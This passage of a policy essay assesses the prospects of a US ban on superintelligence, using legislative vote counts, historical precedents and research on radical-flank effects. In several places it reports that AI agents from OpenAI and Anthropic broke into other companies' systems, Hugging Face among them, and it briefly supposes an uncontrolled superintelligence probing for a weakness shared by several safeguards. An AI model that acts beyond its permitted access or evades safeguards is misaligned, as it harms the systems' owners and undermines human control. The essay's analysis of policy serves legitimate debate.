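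Gun control shows how little a broad majority can achieve when few of its members choose candidates based on the issue. In April 2013, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for more gun sales. The Senate voted 54 to 46 in favour of requiring them, but the measure failed because it needed 60 votes. Opponents of gun control were fewer but much more likely to choose a senator based on that issue.

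### How far the bills have got

The Sanders-Casar bill has not come to a vote in either chamber. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that no AI safety bill seemed to have a critical mass of support in mid-September. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, called consensus on federal AI regulation of any kind "almost unimaginable this year".

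The new Congress will be friendlier to a ban. WilmerHale counted 256 Democrats and 169 Republicans elected to the House, and 55 Democrats and 44 Republicans in the Senate, with a few seats undecided. The law firm expects AI to top the agenda in January. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker who said in September that "we cannot have a moratorium", will lose control of what the House votes on.

But his Democratic successors have not endorsed a ban. When reporters asked House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries about AI in September, he pointed to the work of Representative Lori Trahan. She and Republican Jay Obernolte have proposed that large developers publish safety frameworks. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants strong federal standards and independent testing. Both positions assume that companies will keep building frontier models.

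Even if all Democrats voted together, they would need Republican help. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least five Republicans by WilmerHale's count. Londoño (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that AI laws must also survive a presidential veto. Overriding one takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would then need 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate.

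Casar has some basis for hoping that Republicans will vote for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Republican Senator Josh Hawley wants mandatory federal testing for loss of control, and Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran is co-sponsoring a bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the government order shutdowns. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Sanders both spoke at an event on AI legislation in September. But requiring tests and a kill switch is a much smaller step than forbidding the research that would produce the next model.

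### What the White House wants

Trump has consistently opposed compulsory limits. In September he called warnings about AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. At the United Nations he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" the technology, Roll Call reported.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary agreement. The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their systems from hacking into other computers. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police safety, and the White House was weighing whether to make the agreement legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Even a binding version would regulate how companies build AI without stopping them from building it.

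Political donations may be one obstacle to a ban. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee aligned with President Trump. But Trump also says that whoever wins the AI race will dominate. A president who believes that would oppose a ban even without donations, and replacing the donors' money would not change his mind.

### Whether an incident would change the votes

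Many advocates think that political will could change quickly after a serious accident. The American drug law of 1962 is a good precedent. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years investigating drug companies, but by that June his opponents had stripped much of his bill. In July, newspapers reported that a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration had blocked the American sale of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. By October, Congress had unanimously passed a strong law requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked before selling them.

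The 2013 gun vote is a counterexample. It came four months after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The outcomes probably differed because gun owners had a mass movement that cared intensely about the issue, while drug companies had mainly money. AI companies resemble the drug companies in this respect, which is encouraging for advocates, but people who rely on AI at work might object if a ban threatened the products they use.

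AI incidents have so far produced little legislation. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, and within weeks the federal government responded with the voluntary agreement. Those incidents caused limited harm, and one that killed people would presumably have a larger effect. Legislators might still respond narrowly, for example by requiring better network security after an AI-assisted cyberattack.

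Waiting for a disaster is also a poor plan for people who think the first one could leave no chance to act afterwards. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, makes this point in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), urging governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Advocates can best use the precedent by having a workable text ready, as Kefauver did.

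### Why the makers of CFCs changed sides

An industry can also stop resisting. DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, with about a quarter of the world market. After scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, DuPont and other producers disputed the science for years, and in 1980 the industry set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to fight further regulation. In 1986 the alliance accepted international limits on the growth of production. On 4 March 1988 DuPont still refused to stop making CFCs. A scientific panel then reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

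Evidence of damage was only one reason DuPont supported limits on CFCs. The chemicals brought in about 2 per cent of its revenue, so it could afford to lose them. It also expected to sell the replacements, which cost more and would be hard for smaller rivals to develop. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that a worldwide limit served DuPont's commercial interests. An international treaty also suited the company better than American rules alone, because its foreign competitors would have to obey too.

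AI companies already share that last interest, and several of their leaders have supported a coordinated slowdown. But if 60 per cent of Anthropic's value rests on future models, a ban would cost it far more than a CFC ban could ever have cost DuPont. Large companies with other businesses are less exposed. Amazon could keep selling goods and renting out computers under a ban, though some of its $220 billion investment would be wasted.

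Less capable AI is a good substitute for superintelligence in some uses. A hospital that wants help reading scans can use a specialised system, and an office that wants help with paperwork can use an existing model. But investors are paying for systems that could do most human work, and the only full substitute for an uncontrollable superintelligence would be one that people could control, which nobody knows how to build.

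DuPont did not have its CFC replacements ready either. It had cut back research on them around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it once regulation looked likely again. A ban that ended when developers could prove a system safe might similarly encourage safety research, because the first company with a proof would have an enormous market. A permanent ban like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill offers no such reward, so companies would have reason to keep fighting it.

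### Unable to pass now, or ever

The evidence strongly suggests that Congress will not pass a ban now. Unless Trump changes his mind or many Republicans desert him, that will remain true until his term ends in January 2029. A new president or a scandal like thalidomide could give a ban the votes it needs within months. Britain could move even faster, because a prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the laws the government wants, but the government doesn't want a ban.

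Delay would make a ban more difficult, even if one eventually passes. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it will fall about tenfold by January 2029, and a ban passed then would have to cover much smaller projects. The companies will also have more to lose if their spending keeps rising as it did between 2025 and 2026. A stock-market crash could reverse that, leaving the industry with less money for politics and investors with less future growth to defend.

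## The claim that a ban campaign crowds out smaller measures

Congress is unlikely to pass a ban before 2029, so critics ask what campaigners could achieve in the meantime by asking for less. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a Stanford course on the social and economic impact of AI, wants independent experts to test and approve the more powerful systems. In his Persuasion article *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, he warns that talk of an AI apocalypse risks "drowning out the more sober public deliberation that the technology deserves".

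A ban campaign could crowd out smaller measures in three ways. It could take up time that legislators and their staff would otherwise spend on a testing bill. It could make all AI safety policy look extreme, so a senator who might have voted for audits avoids the whole subject. Or it could divide supporters of regulation, if those who want a ban refuse to work for anything less.

A ban campaign could also help smaller measures. Sociologists call the most extreme part of a movement its *radical flank*, and some think it makes the moderates look more reasonable. A company might be more willing to accept an auditor after hearing a senator propose prison sentences of up to 20 years.

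### Experiments on radical groups

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the larger one, participants first read about an invented climate group whose goal was either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. The experimenters varied the group's tactics separately, so that it either held peaceful marches or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated it.

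Violent tactics by the radical group slightly raised average support for the moderate group, from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100. The radical group's goal made almost no difference to support for the moderates, which averaged 71.5 when the radical group wanted to end fossil fuel use within a year and 71.0 when it allowed 15 years. In the other experiment, on animal rights, tactics also affected support for the moderates, but goals did not. In both experiments, radical goals and radical tactics each substantially reduced support for the radical group itself.

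Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design may favour the moderates, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. Someone who hears about a smashed window in March and a petition in June may just remember both as the work of climate activists. Opponents of a movement can also encourage people to confuse its factions.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, used invented newspaper articles about a British campaign for sustainable university catering and an American one against fracking. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the catering study and lowered support for the radicals in the fracking study. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found that extreme protests didn't benefit a moderate group and reduced support for climate policies such as a carbon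 tax. But a German survey experiment by Joly found that people disliked obstructive protests without becoming significantly less supportive of the activists' goals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports a similar result from studies in Australia and Britain.

Studies of real protests avoid the artificial setting, but they make it harder to tell what caused a change. In 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil blocked the motorway around London. Surveys before and after found that support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.4 to 53.7 per cent, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund pays for disruptive protest, so it has an interest in the result, although the study appeared in *Nature Sustainability*. A United Nations climate summit that opened in the same week may also have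 raised support.

The most detailed field study covers Germany. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments, to see whether coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, changed attitudes to the more moderate Fridays for Future. After a month of heavy coverage, articles became more favourable to the moderates, as did comments in left-leaning outlets, but comments in right-leaning outlets became less favourable. The gains did not last. People who write comments are not typical voters, but the political split matters for AI because an American law will probably need votes from both parties.

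### Radical goals and lawful tactics

The campaign for a superintelligence ban mostly combines a radical goal with ordinary tactics, such as petitions, lobbying and draft bills. In experiments by Simpson and colleagues, this combination did not change support for moderate groups. That result counts against both critics who say the demand discredits everyone who worries about AI and advocates who say it makes audits look mild by comparison.

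A ban may not seem very radical to the public. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, most Americans supported something close to one. By comparison, few would support ending all fossil fuel use within a year. But legislators and company executives may consider a ban far more extreme than voters do, and none of these studies measured how legislators react.

Protest tactics could become a problem. Some members of Stop AI, a small protest group, have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist linked to the group, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. Experimental evidence suggests that an attack would badly damage the group responsible, but whether moderate groups would gain or lose is hard to predict.

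People also defend radical demands by citing their effect on policy. A reply to the forum post *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* argues that Extinction Rebellion's call for Britain to reach net-zero emissions by 2025 helped make a target of 2050 mainstream. Parliament adopted the 2050 target in June 2019, two months after the group blocked parts of central London. However, the government had asked its climate advisers about a net-zero target in October 2018, before Extinction Rebellion's public launch, so the protests may have sped up the decision but did not start the process.

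### Smaller measures since October 2025

On the whole, smaller measures did not fare worse after the Statement on Superintelligence appeared in October 2025, which suggests that the ban campaign did not do them much harm.

California's SB 53 is not evidence for or against the claim, because the governor signed it about three weeks before the Statement. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act is a better test. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, two months after the Statement, on condition of changes that brought it closer to California's law. The ban campaign did not prevent the signing, and although the changes weakened the law, technology companies had been lobbying for a weaker one since before the Statement.

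Attempts to override state laws have been a much bigger obstacle to regulation. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

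The same dispute damaged the most ambitious bipartisan bill. In June 2026, three months before the Sanders-Casar ban, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. It would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

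There is a little evidence that the coalition is divided. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the Obernolte-Trahan draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. But a group can want stronger audits without wanting a ban. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement, has also drafted a safety-testing law, and Max Tegmark described the ban in similar terms in his debate with Dean Ball, reproduced in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*.

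The White House accord of 29 September 2026 came six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their full bill, which makes it the best candidate for a radical flank effect. Six companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

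However, the administration had begun this work earlier. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a White House meeting in early August about a separate voluntary framework that lets the government review frontier models. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that congressional Democrats were still asking to see the framework in October. By the time of the accord, OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, the heads of several companies had called for a slowdown, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. Any of these could have prompted the accord.

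The Paris Call of 9 November was weak. Six countries and ten companies promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China did not sign. It is hard to blame the ban campaign for this, since the United States and Britain had refused to sign an even vaguer declaration in Paris in February 2025, eight months before the Statement.

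British policy was also slow before the campaign began. The Labour Party promised in 2024 to regulate the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but its government had not introduced a bill to do so by the time the Statement appeared.

### What legislators have said

No legislator seems to have said publicly that the ban campaign made a smaller bill lose or gain votes. Legislators' statements and actions give only indirect evidence.

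CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson in September to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. Congress evidently had time, and Johnson chose not to use it for AI. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation after the White House meeting. The Sanders-Casar bill has taken no voting time, though it has presumably occupied some staff.

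Johnson's remark that "we cannot have a moratorium" fits the charge that a ban makes all regulation look extreme, because he could reject the most drastic proposal without discussing audits. But he and Trump had favoured light regulation well before anyone introduced the ban. Casar's later proposal for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement suggests that he saw the size of his first bill as an obstacle, and it shows that someone who starts with a large demand can reduce it.

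Public opinion also has several possible causes. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes focus groups that tested messages about AI. Participants in the first round treated catastrophic risks as conjecture. The researchers then replaced references to Musk, Altman and Amodei with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, and participants in the second round found the message much more persuasive. Focus groups are small and the researchers changed two things at once, but the result suggests that incidents may do more than campaigners to make people take the danger seriously.

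The record therefore gives little support to the claim that the campaign has blocked smaller measures. It also cannot show that the campaign helped them, because nobody knows what would have passed without the campaign. The record covers little more than a year, most of it before the Sanders-Casar bill existed. The new Congress will be a better test, since Democrats will then have to decide which AI bills get floor time.

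### The case for taking small steps first

Dean Ball would oppose an early ban even if it crowded out nothing. In a September 2025 podcast interview, he told Wiblin that some kind of superintelligence is 80 to 90 per cent likely within 20 years. But he thinks governments don't yet know whether the main problem will be AI that escapes control or companies that become too powerful, and that "regulation invites path dependency". A rule written for the wrong problem creates agencies and interests that defend it. For example, restricting open-weight models to keep AI under control might remove the best check on the power of a few companies.

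Ball supports some regulation. He opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but supported SB 53 the next year after newer models impressed him. He prefers several imperfect safeguards to one complete solution. Against engineered diseases, for instance, he wants AI companies to build in protections, DNA manufacturers to check their orders, and governments to watch for outbreaks. If three safeguards each stopped 95 per cent of attacks independently, about one attack in 8,000 would get past all of them.

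That arithmetic is much less reassuring for superintelligence. The safeguards' chances of failure can be multiplied only if they fail for different reasons, and a system that outperforms people at everything could look for a weakness common to all three. Ball's worry about path dependency also applies to waiting, because each year without limits adds investors, data centres and published models that make a later ban harder. Governments can repeal a mistaken ban, though perhaps with difficulty, but they may not be able to undo the release of a system nobody controls. Ball's case is therefore strongest for people who expect clear warnings before such a release.

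Matt Sheehan makes a similar argument about diplomacy. Sheehan wants to avoid "the pitfalls of setting unrealistically high goals at the start" and would treat a binding agreement with China as a bonus. The ozone treaties developed in roughly this way. A 1985 convention set no limits on CFCs, the 1987 protocol required producers to halve their output, and governments agreed to a full phase-out only in 1990.

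Nuclear testing supports neither side as clearly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a complete ban in 1958 but could not agree on inspections. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. That summer the three countries settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor from a distance. The demand for a complete ban had led to a useful smaller measure, but that measure also relieved public anger about radioactive fallout, and the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Governments did not agree on the text of a complete ban until 1996.

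### Advocates' reasons for asking for more

Many advocates see no need to choose between a ban and smaller measures. Scher and colleagues propose a staged path for their treaty that begins with transparency, and they want governments to start counting chips long before a halt. SB 53 fits that path well, because officials would learn from incident reports which companies were losing control of their systems, and whistleblower protection would encourage the people most likely to reveal a secret project. A ban campaigner who opposed such a law for being too weak would make a ban harder to enforce.

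ControlAI is less interested in partial measures. Leahy and Alfour argue that policies that do not directly target superintelligence "will predictably fail" to address the worst risks. If American companies could not build new data centres, for example, they could put the money into better algorithms or build abroad. This is a good argument against relying on small measures, but not against passing them, since a testing law could prevent a biological attack even if it did nothing to stop superintelligence.

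Whether some crowding out would be acceptable depends on how much more a ban would achieve than smaller measures. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, and that a ban would cut it to 5 per cent while a testing law would cut it to 19 per cent. The ban would then reduce the risk 15 times as much as the testing law. A campaign that made the ban one percentage point more likely would be worthwhile unless it made the testing law more than 15 points less likely. For a critic who thinks evasion would keep the risk at 18 per cent even under a ban, that limit should be two points. Most of the disagreement about crowding out may therefore come from disagreement about whether a ban would work.

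### Which smaller measures face the same objections

Advocates also reply that if problems with verification and China make a ban infeasible, they make a slowdown infeasible too. This is largely true of the best-known alternative, Amodei's proposed waiting periods of perhaps 60 to 90 days. A company that produced two much more capable models a year would wait four to six months each year. Chinese companies are about six months behind, so they could catch up within 12 to 18 months if the waits stopped all progress and they kept their own pace. Catching up would take longer in practice because the waits would not stop all progress, but critics raise the same problem against a national ban.

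The reply fails against measures that a country would want whatever its rivals did.

| Measure | Cost to a country that acts alone | Need for foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Eventually its whole lead | High |
| Waiting periods between models | Part of its lead each year | High if other countries promise to wait too |
| Tests before release | Small, unless the regulator often refuses approval | None for domestic companies |
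| Safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection | Very small | None |
| Checks on DNA orders and better cyberdefence | Almost none | None |

Sheehan's approach depends on this difference. The measures lower in the table would work better if other countries adopted them too. For example, a terrorist turned away by an American DNA company could try a foreign one. But the American check would be useful in the meantime, whereas an American ban might achieve little if China built superintelligence six months later.

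The measures that need no foreign agreement are mostly the ones that slow development least, so they are poor substitutes for a ban if the danger is superintelligence itself. Better protection against model theft is a partial exception. A country could require it on its own without giving up its lead, and if governments later agreed on a ban, foreign rivals and secret developers would have less to copy.
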